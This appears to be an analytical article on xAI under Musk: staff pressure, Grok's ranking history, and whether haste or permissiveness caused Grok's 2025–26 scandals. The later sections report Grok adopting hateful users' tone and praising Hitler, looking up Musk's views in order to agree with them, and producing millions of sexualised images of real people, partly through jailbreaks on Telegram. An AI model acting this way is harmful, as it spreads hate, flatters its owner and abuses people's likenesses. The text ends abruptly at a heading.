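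Musk may have had good reason not to repeat the Twitter ultimatum at xAI. He wanted thousands of people to leave Twitter and did not much mind which ones. At xAI, the people most likely to accept three months' pay and leave would be the researchers whom rivals were already trying to hire, and he needed them. xAI's staff had also joined knowing they would work for Musk, so there was less reason to ask them to agree to his terms. He has instead cut one team at a time, which lets him choose who goes. Employees outside a threatened team do not have to decide whether to stay, though they can see what happened to the last team he cut.

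### Is there a case for doing it fast?

The best argument for cutting off access immediately is security. An AI company's data and code are easy to copy, and someone who has just lost their job has a motive to take them. Most people would find it harsh to learn they were fired because their login stopped working, but a company can avoid that by telling them a few minutes beforehand.

Speed also lets a company move money and computing power away from a failing project before it falls further behind. This matters more in AI than in most industries because a respectable product can become obsolete within a few months. Keeping 60 people on a video tool the company no longer wants to improve also does them little good if they could build something better elsewhere.

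Neither argument explains why xAI dismissed the tutors so hastily in September 2025. It had promised to keep paying them for weeks, so dismissing them that Friday saved little in wages. If 500 people worked full time at $50 an hour, their pay came to $1 million a week, and xAI got no work for it after they left. It could have given them a week to take the tests, used the results properly, and had useful work from them in the meantime.

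The Next Web's *Elon Musk is tearing xAI down to build it back up. Again* mentions the argument that a company run by Musk can look hopeless shortly before it recovers. Tesla survived the Model 3 crisis, and SpaceX's first three rockets failed before the fourth succeeded. These precedents are good reasons not to write xAI off, but weaker reasons for dismissing people quickly, because dismissals were only part of how Tesla recovered.

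The same article, citing several people familiar with the company, reports that morale was poor by March because xAI had lost so many senior staff to burnout and Musk's management. After a round of dismissals, the remaining staff also have to take over unfinished work, often without being able to ask the person who started it. This is a particular problem at xAI because, by Ghori's account, people wrote very little down.

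## Has the pressure made xAI competitive?

Musk argues that pressure makes a company fast and that the fastest company wins. "If you are moving faster, you will be the leader," he told xAI's staff when he reorganised the company in February 2026, according to Bloomberg. He had made the same argument about hours a year earlier, while cutting government costs in Washington. Smith (2025), in *Elon Musk says his DOGE team works 120 hours a week*, quotes his boast that his team's "bureaucratic opponents optimistically work 40 hours a week", which he said was why they were losing.

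Pressure may not make people work faster, at least not for long. Even if it does, a company can move very fast without getting ahead if it keeps changing direction or loses the people who know how to do the work.

### The data centre

The best evidence for Musk's approach is Colossus, the Memphis data centre whose first part xAI brought online in 122 days in 2024. By March 2026 it had more than 200,000 Nvidia chips and was one of the largest AI training sites in the world, according to The Next Web. Construction suits Musk's methods because everyone on the site knows what the finished building has to do and can see what is missing, and a manager who sets a deadline can tell on the day whether it has been met.

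xAI then struggled to use what it had built, and left more than half of the capacity idle in 2025. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, summarises a Bloomberg report that explains some of the trouble. SpaceX ran into delays in passing data when it tried to link the site to two other campuses more than ten miles away. The network equipment was ageing, and the building contained several generations of Nvidia chips. During a training run, thousands of chips work on the same model and constantly exchange results, so one slow link or slow group of chips can hold up all the others. SpaceX's newer sites use a single generation.

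Any site that grows over two years may end up with a mixture of chips, because Nvidia keeps releasing new ones. Hurry could also have contributed, since a company that wants a data centre within four months buys whatever chips it can get, but Bloomberg's explanation, as Constantin gives it, does not mention the 122 days.

The spare capacity has turned out to be very valuable. Its biggest customer is Anthropic, the company whose models xAI is trying hardest to beat. Anthropic was paying $1.25 billion a month for Colossus in June 2026 and will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything Anthropic ordered, according to IBTimes UK's *Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them*. At that rate, two months' rent would nearly equal what the AI business lost in all of 2025, although SpaceX has to pay for the chips and electricity out of it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has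 praised the quality of the computing power, TechRadar reports. Musk's speed at building therefore did produce a computing business that competes with anyone's.

### Where Grok has ranked

Grok's rankings are a more direct test of Musk's theory than the data centre, which was only a means to a better model. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines its results into a single score called the Intelligence Index. In July 2025 Grok 4 ranked first on the index, slightly ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini-high, Scientific American reported. Grok 4 also led the publicly available models on ARC-AGI, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, and the foundation that runs the test confirmed the result on problems xAI had not seen. xAI was two years and four months old and had overtaken companies that started several years earlier.

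xAI lost the lead, recovered much of the ground in the summer of 2026, and slipped again in the autumn. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a big improvement in July, and *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported a further one in August. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) published a harder version of its index. Another website, Arena, ranks models by having people vote between two anonymous answers. The Chinese technology site IT之家 published Arena's results for late November in *AI 大模型周榜* (2026).

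| Date | Grok's position | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Grok 4 first | Artificial Analysis |
| 8 July 2026 | Grok 4.5 fourth, 16 points above Grok 4.3 | Artificial Analysis |
| 12 August 2026 | Grok 4.6 level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, two points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | Artificial Analysis |
| 27 October 2026 | No Grok model in the top six | Artificial Analysis, revised index |
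| 23–29 November 2026 | No Grok model in the overall top ten; Grok 4.7 29th for building web pages | Arena |

August was xAI's high point of the year. Grok 4.6 was cheap, at $0.84 per task, and finished long office assignments in about 53 steps, compared with 103 for Claude Opus 5. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reported that Musk predicted Grok 4.7 would arrive in three to four weeks and "exceed all current models".

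Grok 4.7 took nearly six weeks and did not surpass all its rivals. SpaceXAI's own comparison in *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) shows it beating Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on three of seven tests. It was well ahead on legal work and electrical engineering, and it cost $6 for the same amount of output that Anthropic sold for $50. On command-line tasks lasting several hours, it scored 38 per cent to Fable's 58. Grok 4.7 was a good product at a low price, but not what Musk had promised. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 the day after Grok 4.7 came out.

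On 10 November, someone asked Musk how the unreleased Grok 4.8 compared with Opus 5.5. "Not as good," he replied. "Opus 5.5 is a masterpiece." He expected Grok 5 to overtake it in two or three months, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*. But Anthropic had released a stronger model, Fable 5.2, the day before. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that it went to the top of the Intelligence Index. In June, Musk had promised a new model every month, but seven weeks after Grok 4.7 he could give no date for the general release of its successor.

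The Arena results make xAI look weaker than it is. OpenAI, which is clearly still competitive, also had no model in the overall top ten that week. xAI's 29th place in web programming is harder to excuse, because Musk had spent the year trying to catch up in programming, and several Chinese companies ranked higher.

Grok is close enough to the leading models to sell, especially on price, and a company as young as xAI could hardly have expected more. However, it is not the leader Musk said speed would make it.

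The pressure also cannot easily explain both xAI's rise and its fall, because it seems to have stayed much the same throughout. Musk was sleeping at the office in the weeks before Grok 4 took first place, and nothing suggests that he relaxed during the months when it fell behind. xAI recovered in the summer of 2026, but Artificial Analysis (2026) noted in July that Meta and two Chinese companies, Moonshot and Z AI, had also come within ten points of the leader since early June. The four companies have different managers, so their catching up within the same six weeks probably had a common cause, such as methods that had become easier to copy.

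### Musk's own verdict

Musk himself admitted in March 2026 that xAI "was not built right" and said it was "being rebuilt from the foundations up", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (2026) reports that he compared the rebuilding to an earlier one at Tesla.

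Musk's main complaint was about the programming tools, and his own staff seem to have shared it. *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that xAI employees who used AI to write their code often used Anthropic's Claude. Pearl also describes Musk's first speech to the staff of Cursor, which SpaceX finished buying in August. Five anonymous people told The Information that Musk said xAI had "fallen behind" and that he wasn't used to losing.

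That same month, he renamed the AI engineers' group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete" and showed them data on how far they trailed their rivals, IBTimes UK reports. In November, Michael Nicolls, the division's president, told staff that they were falling behind Anthropic.

A boss who wants people to work harder has a reason to tell them they are losing, and Musk had done so before, when he said that Tesla was "single-digit weeks" from death. The chat's name understated Grok's test performance, since Grok 4.6 came within two points of first place that August. It was a more accurate description of Grok's finances. Nicolas Owens, an analyst at Morningstar, told The New York Times that renting out chips earned SpaceX substantially more than Grok did.

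If xAI had to rebuild its product because teams had rushed it, the company later lost the time they had saved. There is a little evidence that they did rush. In May 2026 The Information reported a source's claim that deadlines had led teams at xAI to cut corners. One anonymous person cannot establish how common that was, and companies that take their time also have to throw software away. But the claim fits Musk's description of the company's foundations.

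### Do longer hours produce more?

Musk's old claim is that someone who works 100 hours a week gets twice as much done as someone who works 50. This is hard to check at an AI company because nobody can count what an engineer produces. Economists have found better data in British munitions factories of the First World War, which suspended the usual limits on hours and recorded their workers' output.

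*The Productivity of Working Hours* (Pencavel, 2014) used records of about 200 workers in a factory in the English Midlands, mostly women who shaped parts for shells. The records gave 122 weekly figures for average hours and output across four groups of workers, with weeks of 24 to 72.5 hours. Pencavel fitted a curve that could change shape at 49 hours. Below that point, output rose in proportion to hours. Above it, each extra hour added less than the one before, and total output peaked at about 63 hours. Workers produced about as much in 56 hours as in 70.

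Economists express such results as an elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when hours rise by 1 per cent. In a later version of Pencavel's study, the elasticity was 1.0 for weeks below 49 hours and 0.17 for longer ones, according to soon.works' *Does an extra hour of work produce an extra hour of output?*. If the elasticity stayed at 0.17, going from 50 hours to 100 would raise output by 13 per cent, compared with 100 per cent by Musk's sum. Even 13 per cent may be too high, because Pencavel's curve turns downwards after 63 hours. None of the groups in the study came near a 100-hour week, however, so the actual effect of working that long is unknown.

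A week that included Sunday work also produced about 10 per cent less than a week of the same hours without it. Pencavel estimated that 48 hours over six days produced slightly more output than 70 hours over seven. *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* (Pencavel, 2016) examined how a long week affected the next one for the same workers, on the hypothesis that people who have had too little time to recover start the new week tired. On this view, a burst of long hours can be worthwhile, but soon stops being so if repeated.

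Pencavel acknowledges the study's weaknesses. Readers used to thousands of observations might find his "almost anecdotal". Patriotism may have kept exhausted people going in a way that peacetime work would not. Workers who fell ill dropped out of the figures, which makes long hours look less harmful than they were. Nobody assigned the hours at random. soon.works compares the study with a 2017 one by Marion Collewet and Jan Sauermann, who followed call-centre staff over 33,123 working days. They found that working 1 per cent more hours in a day was associated with about 0.9 per cent more calls, with no threshold.

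The exact thresholds of 49 and 63 hours probably don't carry over to xAI, but the general pattern, in which each extra hour is worth less than the last, very likely does. A woman turning shell fuses in 1916 repeated one operation all day and was paid by the piece, so her tiredness immediately reduced her count. An engineer training Grok spends part of the night waiting for a training run, and may have one idea in a month that matters more than everything else. Some programming also takes an hour to get back into, which favours long sessions. But a tired engineer can ruin a week's work by thousands of chips without noticing, which is far more damage than a machinist does by spoiling a fuse.

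Long hours give xAI little advantage over rivals that work just as late, and some OpenAI and Anthropic employees say people there often do. Musk could argue that even a small gain is worth having in a race, but that holds only if xAI's staff work longer than its rivals'.

### The people who left

Pencavel's workers also differed from xAI's in how easily they could leave, which may matter more than the difference in machinery. Under a 1915 law, munitions workers needed a certificate from their old employer to move to another munitions employer, so overworked machinists had to stay, and they made fewer shells. AI researchers can leave whenever they like and take everything they know to a competitor. The harm from long hours at xAI is therefore more likely to show up in resignations than in each person's output.

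xAI has had plenty of them. By the end of March 2026, all eleven of Musk's co-founders had left, including the head of the team responsible for the first stage of training. The more than 50 people whom The Information counted as leaving between February and May made up only about 4 per cent of the staff, which would be unremarkable if they had been a random selection. But they were researchers and engineers, from the part of the company that invents things and is hardest to replace.

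Burnout was reportedly one of the reasons people left xAI, and long hours are also linked to serious illness. Smith notes that the World Health Organization found a 35 per cent higher risk of stroke among people who worked 55 hours a week or more than among those who worked 35 to 40. At least one co-founder, Jimmy Ba, reportedly resigned amid tension over demands to improve the models' performance, which is about the most direct public evidence linking pressure to a departure.

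People also had other reasons to leave. Meta had reportedly offered top researchers as much as $300 million over four years, enough to attract even someone who was happy at xAI. Many at xAI were also newly rich, at least on paper, because the merger had given them SpaceX shares. The last co-founders left almost exactly three years after xAI began, about as long as Gergely Orosz thought most people would work extreme hours for a fortune. On this reading, the departures were part of the bargain, and Musk got three years of intense work from some of the best researchers in the field. Wealth makes it easier to leave, but it doesn't explain why so many went in the weeks after the merger, before they could sell their shares on the open market.

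It is hard to show that losing the founders hurt Grok. The model's biggest recorded gains of 2026 came in July and August, after they had left. The founders may have done some of the work behind those gains, and engineers from Starlink and Cursor had arrived to help. Still, Grok should have got worse if the founders had been irreplaceable.

Replacing them was expensive, though. Musk went back through rejected job applications and publicly apologised to the "many talented people" xAI had turned down. He also bought Cursor for $60 billion and told its staff they were his way of catching up. Forty-five Cursor employees had left since SpaceX announced a partnership with the company in April, according to Pearl.

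### A late start and too many plans

xAI's late start is the most sympathetic explanation for its position. OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months before Musk founded the company, and had been working on language models for years. This may explain why Grok was behind in 2023 and 2024. It cannot explain why Grok fell behind again after reaching first place in July 2025, because by then xAI had made up the lost time.

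Changes of plan explain that better. *Chaos at xAI* (Elmarhar, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Bloomberg described a company with shifting priorities and frequent changes of leadership. Many teams had a single mission, "Catch Claude", and some named their Slack channels after it. Whenever Anthropic released a major update, they tried to match it. A target like that keeps people busy, but a team that waits to see what its rival has done before deciding what to build will usually stay behind.

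Musk also stopped and restarted projects, including Macrohard. In November he announced that engineers had replaced much of the software that trains and runs Grok with new C and C++ code, partly by drawing on Starlink's experience. That may help later, but Musk called Grok 4.8 "not yet incredible".

Long hours and short deadlines did not have to lead to this. Musk could have kept both and stuck to one plan for a year, much as he did with Colossus, and Grok might have been better for it. But the impatience behind his deadlines also makes him change plans, and it is doubtful that anyone working for him could get one without the other. The pressure probably did improve xAI's performance in its first two and a half years, when its job was to do quickly, and on a larger scale, what other companies had already shown to be possible. Since then, xAI has needed researchers to stay long enough to find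 something its rivals have not, and the pressure has probably hindered that more than it has helped.

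## Did haste cause Grok's safety failures?

Grok was involved in three scandals between May 2025 and January 2026. In May it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball. In July it praised Adolf Hitler for much of a day. In late December it began posting large numbers of sexualised pictures on X, many of them of real women and some of children.

Critics tend to blame all three on recklessness, but that word covers two different faults. One is haste, where a company wants its product to be safe but doesn't take the time to check. The other is permissiveness, where it knows roughly what the product will do and releases it anyway, because it wants fewer limits or doesn't much mind the consequences. Musk's deadlines can explain haste, but xAI could have been just as permissive if its staff had worked normal hours.

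One way to tell whether haste or xAI's aims caused the failures is to imagine that the company had kept the same aims but taken another month before each one. If the failures would still have happened, haste was not the main cause. It is also possible that too few people were responsible for catching problems, or that any chatbot that answers the public on a social network would have failed in the same way.

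### "White genocide", May 2025

The first incident had a precedent in February 2025, when an xAI employee added a line to Grok's system prompt telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, the co-founder who led engineering, said the employee had done this "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", as Nolan reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025). xAI removed the line after users, who could read the prompt, noticed it and complained. Babuschkin concluded that the system was working as it should, though it had relied on users to catch the mistake after it reached the public.

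In the early hours of 14 May somebody changed Grok's prompt again. For several hours Grok answered questions about a television service's new name or cuts to health spending by bringing up South Africa, according to a Wired report quoted in Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reproduces a reply to a question about a baseball pitcher's pay that did not mention baseball. Grok called the claim of genocide against white farmers "highly debated", although there is no evidence that South Africa has organised killings of white farmers. That week it also expressed doubt that six million Jews died in the Holocaust, and xAI later attributed this to the same prompt change.

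xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and said that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, to stop employees from editing them without review, and to monitor Grok constantly. As *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa* points out, it did not disclose who had made the change or how.

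A few minutes of testing would have exposed the fault. But xAI said someone had bypassed an existing check, and nothing it disclosed suggests a deadline was involved. More staff would have helped only a little, because a rule that one person can bypass needs a technical lock that blocks every edit until a second person approves it.

Whoever made the change almost certainly did it on purpose, because an instruction about one country's politics does not get into a prompt by accident. It is less clear whether the company wanted it. People naturally suspected Musk, who grew up in South Africa and was promoting the same claim at the time, as was Trump. xAI said the change violated its policies, and nobody has produced evidence that Musk asked for it. The company could have done a lot to settle the question by explaining who was responsible.

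Changing one sentence in a system prompt can derail rivals' chatbots too, which is a reason to guard the prompt closely. The evidence suggests that an insider acted deliberately and weak controls failed to stop them. Haste contributed indirectly at most. xAI valued engineers who acted without waiting for permission, as the employee in February had done.

### Sixteen hours in July

By the summer xAI was openly trying to make Grok less left-wing. In June Musk accused the chatbot of "parroting legacy media" and asked X users for politically incorrect but true statements to train it on. According to Czopek, the replies included claims that second-hand smoke is not real and that Michelle Obama is a man. On 4 July Musk announced that Grok had improved significantly. That weekend xAI added two lines to the public system prompt, telling Grok to assume that the media's viewpoints were biased and to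 "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect".

These edits measurably changed Grok's answers. The Decoder reported that The New York Times put the same questions to successive versions of Grok and found that by 11 July its answers had moved to the right on more than half of them. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination.

xAI blamed the Hitler posts on a different change. In a statement quoted at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), it said that at about 11 p.m. California time on 7 July it had updated some code "upstream" of the chatbot. This was part of the software that Grok's replies on X depended on, not the language model itself. The update added a set of old instructions that xAI had meant to retire. xAI then removed instructions selectively to see which ones caused the trouble, and blamed three:

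- Grok should tell it like it is and be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should pick up the tone and language of the post it was answering and match them in its reply.
- It should reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging, and avoid repeating information already in the post.

Together the three lines removed most of Grok's resistance to whoever was talking to it, though each could pass for harmless advice to a comedian. If a user wrote something racist, the first line discouraged a polite reply, the second steered Grok towards the same tone, and the third discouraged a dry summary of the facts. xAI said that Grok had set aside its "core values" to be engaging and had reinforced any leanings users had already shown in a thread, including hate speech. Each reply also became part of the thread that Grok read before writing the next one.

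The best-known exchange began when an apparent troll account named Cindy Steinberg celebrated the deaths of children in a Texas flood. Grok connected the surname with a neo-Nazi meme about Jews. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, Grok recommended Hitler, and later called itself "MechaHitler". In a letter to Musk published by the US Senate (2025), members of Congress from both parties wrote that Grok had repeated one antisemitic trope more than 100 times in an hour. They saw "clear and significant gaps" in how xAI reviewed its products before release.

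Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. That explanation is partly right, because trolls were competing to see what they could get it to write. But Engadget noted that some of the Nazi references came without such prompting, and xAI itself said its instructions had made Grok compliant.

#### Why nobody stopped it

xAI said that it normally tests a new model, then tests it again as part of the X chatbot, and tries out the system prompt on simulated users of different kinds. Either the update of 7 July skipped these tests or the tests missed the problem. After the incident, xAI checked its repair by simulating the threads that had set Grok off, so it had the means to run a similar test beforehand. In May it had promised that nobody would change the prompt without review. Less than eight weeks later, new instructions reached Grok through another part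 of the software.

*MechaHitler*, a video by 80,000 Hours, a group that campaigns about the dangers of AI, makes the fullest case for haste. The update came less than 48 hours before the launch of Grok 4, the biggest in xAI's history. Babuschkin, who left soon afterwards, had described a "maniacal sense of urgency" at the company. 80,000 Hours connects this urgency with the first two steps of Musk's engineering method, questioning requirements and deleting parts. The account is plausible but circumstantial, because nobody has shown that the engineer who made the update was in a hurry or working on the launch.

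The five-step method could even have helped. xAI called the old instructions "deprecated", a programmer's word for something obsolete but still there. An engineer who followed step two would have deleted them, so the update could not have brought them back.

Thin monitoring probably explains why the incident lasted so long. 11 p.m. in California is morning in Poland, and 80,000 Hours found that Polish users noticed the change in Grok's behavior well before xAI did. The company noticed the next morning and did not switch off Grok's replies until 3:13 p.m. Either it had not set up the constant monitoring it promised in May, or the monitoring team missed the change. Publishing the prompts did not help either, because the lines that caused the problem came from somewhere else.

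Other companies have had similar accidents. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, where users taught it to deny the Holocaust. It too lasted about 16 hours. In 2023 an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for a journalist and urged him to leave his wife. Public chatbots can clearly fail in ways their makers never wanted. But ignorance is a poor excuse for xAI, because AI developers had known since Tay the risk of letting a chatbot on Twitter copy its users.

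Read's *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* discusses a rival theory from Wyatt Walls, who tests language models as a hobby. Walls suggested that xAI had quietly put Grok 4 on X before announcing it. During the episode, Grok answered a question about Jeffrey Epstein as if it were Musk, and Grok 4 was later found to tend to consult Musk's opinions. If Walls is right, xAI tested a new model on the public without warning, and haste becomes a much better explanation. xAI, however, said the cause was independent of the underlying model.

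Permissiveness explains a good deal of what Grok wrote that day. Someone at xAI had once deliberately written the line about not being afraid to offend, and another of the revived lines called Grok "maximally based", internet slang for holding opinions without caring who objects. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, told Siddiqui and colleagues that he used to show her messages in which he asked xAI's engineers to make Grok more "based". She is in a custody dispute with him and has reason to make him look bad, but the prompt did contain the word. xAI also kept the approach afterwards. According to MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated*, Grok 4's prompt still allowed politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated.

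But nobody at xAI seems to have wanted a chatbot that praised Hitler, and the company switched it off. An extra month might well have prevented this failure if xAI had used it to check the upstream code. The evidence therefore suggests that the failure had two causes, a permissive style that left little margin for error and a change that reached millions of people without adequate testing.

#### The launch the next day

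xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July as planned, and two more faults soon appeared. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quoted the company's explanation. When people asked Grok 4 its surname, it searched the internet, found the jokes of the previous week and answered "MechaHitler". When they asked what it thought about something, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said, so as to agree with them.

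Testing before July could not have revealed the first fault, because the joke did not exist yet. The second was easier to find, because a tester who asked Grok 4 for its opinion on a few controversial subjects and looked at its searches would probably have seen Musk's name. xAI said it had tested the model internally but gave no details, and Fortune (2025) reported that the company released Grok 4 without the safety report that leading AI companies usually publish. According to 80,000 Hours, Musk's posts suggest that xAI launched the model within about a week of the final training run. Haste explains the second fault, which was small, better than it explains any of the three scandals.

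### The images on X

In late December 2025, X began letting users edit any photograph on the network by asking Grok. They could tell it to put the person pictured in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, dates the launch to 29 December.

Musk helped popularize the use of Grok to put people in bikinis. On 31 December he shared a picture of himself in a bikini and one of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body superimposed on it. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted about 312,000 images in the nine days before those posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after. Reuters counted 102 attempts to put people in bikinis in ten minutes on a Friday in early January, DW reported.

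X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still supplied leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Siddiqui and colleagues found that American users could still make such images in Grok's separate app, even after xAI promised to restrict the app in countries where the images are illegal.

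#### How many images?

CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok had posted in 11 days, and used an AI tool to help sort them. It counted an image as sexualised if it was photorealistic and showed a person in a sexual position, in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, or with sexual fluids. In the sample, 12,995 images (65 per cent) met this definition, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and in 101 of those the person appeared to be a child. Scaled up to all the images Grok posted in that period, this gives an estimated 3,002,712 sexualised images, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

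The larger figure is statistically reliable for what it measures. The smaller one is less precise because it is based on only 101 cases. Sampling error alone gives it a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age would widen it.

The estimate's definition of "sexualised" matters more than its arithmetic, because an ordinary beach photograph would count. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* explains that CCDH did not examine the prompts or the original pictures, so it could not tell how many images showed real people, how many were sexualised to begin with, or who had consented. CCDH also did not find that all 23,000 images of children were illegal. Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) goes further than the estimate by calling them child sexual abuse material.

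CCDH is also an opponent of Musk's. He sued it in 2023 over its research on hate speech at X, and a court dismissed the case. But two other groups reached broadly similar results with different methods. One was AI Forensics, a European research group. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026) summarised its study.

| Who counted | Material | Result |
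|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 20,000 images, 29 December to 8 January | 65% sexualised images of men, women or children |
| The New York Times | 525,000 images, 1 to 7 January | At least 41% sexualised images of women |
| AI Forensics | 50,000 posts mentioning Grok, 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in "minimal attire" |

The lowest of these figures still amounts to 1.8 million images in nine days. By comparison, one of the largest websites for fake sexual videos of real people held 43,000 at its peak in 2023.

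#### Musk's explanation

Musk said in January that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". He said Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal, but that "adversarial hacking" of prompts might sometimes produce something unexpected, and that xAI would fix the bug immediately if that happened.

The first statement could be true and still not answer the complaint, since many of the children in CCDH's sample were in bikinis. Some users did trick Grok. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 study of the technology behind such images, lists a January report by 404 Media on a Telegram channel whose members kept finding ways around Grok's limits. But most people didn't need tricks, because Grok did what they asked in plain English. The repair wasn't immediate either. The second restriction came 16 days after the launch, and Holyrood reported that 29 of the 101 images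 of children in CCDH's sample were still public the next day.

### What xAI knew beforehand

The Washington Post's February 2026 investigation contains most of what is known about the causes. Musk was promoting a measure at xAI called "user active seconds", which rewards long conversations. A chatbot scores far higher on it by flirting with a user for an hour than by answering a question correctly in ten seconds.

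xAI's products soon followed the measure. That summer it released Ani, an animated companion in a short black dress. Siddiqui and colleagues obtained its instructions from the source code of Grok's website and verified them. xAI had directed Ani to be extremely jealous, to expect the user's undivided adoration and to be "always a little horny". Instructions for other companions were about keeping the conversation going. This is stronger evidence than an interview, because it shows what the company actually wrote.

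xAI changed its rules for labelling as well. Three people said that it had originally told staff on several teams to skip sexual material, so that Grok would not learn to make it. By summer 2025, according to two people, it had dropped that caution. One who worked on the image generator said they were told that labelling AI-made nudes was fine. Another said the audio team regularly trained Grok on sexually explicit conversations. These accounts are mostly anonymous, but they fit the instructions for Ani and a waiver, obtained by the Post, in which staff agreed to work with such content.

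None of this amounts to a decision to undress real people. Musk's stated policy was that, with adult settings on, Grok could show "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", much as an R-rated film might. A company can offer adults sexual content about fictional characters and still refuse to undress real people in photos.

xAI had plenty of warning that Grok was not refusing. 404 Media reported in May 2025 that it would remove women's clothes in public on X. In June a post about it received more than 27 million views. The person who worked on the image generator told the Post that requests to undress someone had been common since the spring, and estimated that Grok complied about 90 per cent of the time. Two people said that safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities.

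xAI would therefore have learned little new from more testing. It had about seven months between the first public reports and the December launch, far more than the hypothetical extra month, and it used them to make the tool easier to access. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, is examining whether X updated its risk assessment before making a significant change (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). If X did not, that would be a failure to check, but newspapers had already reported what the check would have found.

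Understaffing made matters worse. xAI's safety team, whose job was to prevent disasters such as cyberweapons, reportedly had two or three members for most of 2025. In early December, weeks before the launch, three senior people responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced that they were leaving. Safety staff at X struggled to find out which xAI team to contact. Their filters checked images against a database of known illegal ones, so they would miss a picture that Grok had just made. A larger team could have built better filters, but it could not have made managers listen to the warnings they had already received.

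Other image generators have also produced sexual deepfakes, and David Evan Harris of the University of California, Berkeley, told the Post that companies across the industry were loosening their limits on realistic images of people. But David Thiel, a former chief technology officer of the Stanford Internet Observatory, said that Grok was "completely unlike" any other image-altering service. xAI had chosen to run it inside a huge social network and post the results where the victim and everyone else could see them. X blocked most bikini requests within about two weeks, which suggests that it could have blocked them before the launch.

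The scandal brought Grok more downloads. Its daily average was 72 per cent higher from 1 to 19 January than in the same period of December, according to figures from the market research firm Sensor Tower in the Post. Grok entered the top ten free apps on Apple's store after long ranking dozens of places below ChatGPT, and Musk boasted about it. The rise means that xAI had little commercial reason to hurry the repair. It doesn't prove that the company wanted a scandal, and some people probably downloaded the app out of curiosity.

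Permissiveness was the main cause of the images. xAI wanted more engagement, had relaxed its rules on sexual material and released the tool despite warnings. One stricter rule about photographs of real people would have prevented most of the harm on X without slowing the company down.

### Where haste and permissiveness meet

The two faults are harder to separate in practice than in theory. Musk's wish to change Grok's politics was a matter of taste, but he pursued it largely by editing the system prompt of a live product, which was hasty. After the Hitler posts, he admitted that several hours of work on the prompt had failed to keep Grok from being either "woke" or MechaHitler. Retraining the model would have taken far longer but might have worked better.

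Haste and priorities also both contributed to xAI having only two or three people on its safety team, but priorities mattered more. A company in a hurry may not get round to hiring safety staff, but xAI managed to hire about 1,500 AI tutors and buy some 200,000 chips. One of The Information's sources claimed that deadlines led teams to cut corners, which is evidence of haste at xAI but does not connect a particular deadline with any of these three incidents.

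A permissive chatbot also needs more testing than a cautious one. Testers can simply check that a chatbot refuses all sexual requests, but if it may undress imaginary adults and not real ones, they have to check that it can tell the difference, across languages and euphemisms. xAI took on this harder job with fewer people. After the January scandal, it advertised for more safety staff, including someone to build software to detect abuse and threats to children.

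## How did staff react to the Grok scandals?

After Grok praised Adolf Hitler in July 2025, some of the people who trained it argued about the episode in a Slack channel with more than a thousand members, Business Insider reported that month. Several were angry or embarrassed, and one announced they were resigning. Others replied that such incidents were normal for a new technology.

The defenders had a point, since Microsoft's Tay had failed in much the same way nine years earlier. But tutors who spent their days rating Grok's answers would naturally be embarrassed when it called itself MechaHitler, even though they hadn't caused the failure, which xAI traced to old instructions in its code.

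The tutors' complaints had no effect that is known outside the company. xAI publicly apologised for the posts, but users and politicians were also complaining by then, and nothing links the apology to the tutors. The company dismissed about a third of the team two months later, but no evidence emerged that it had targeted those who complained.

### The waiver and Project Rabbit

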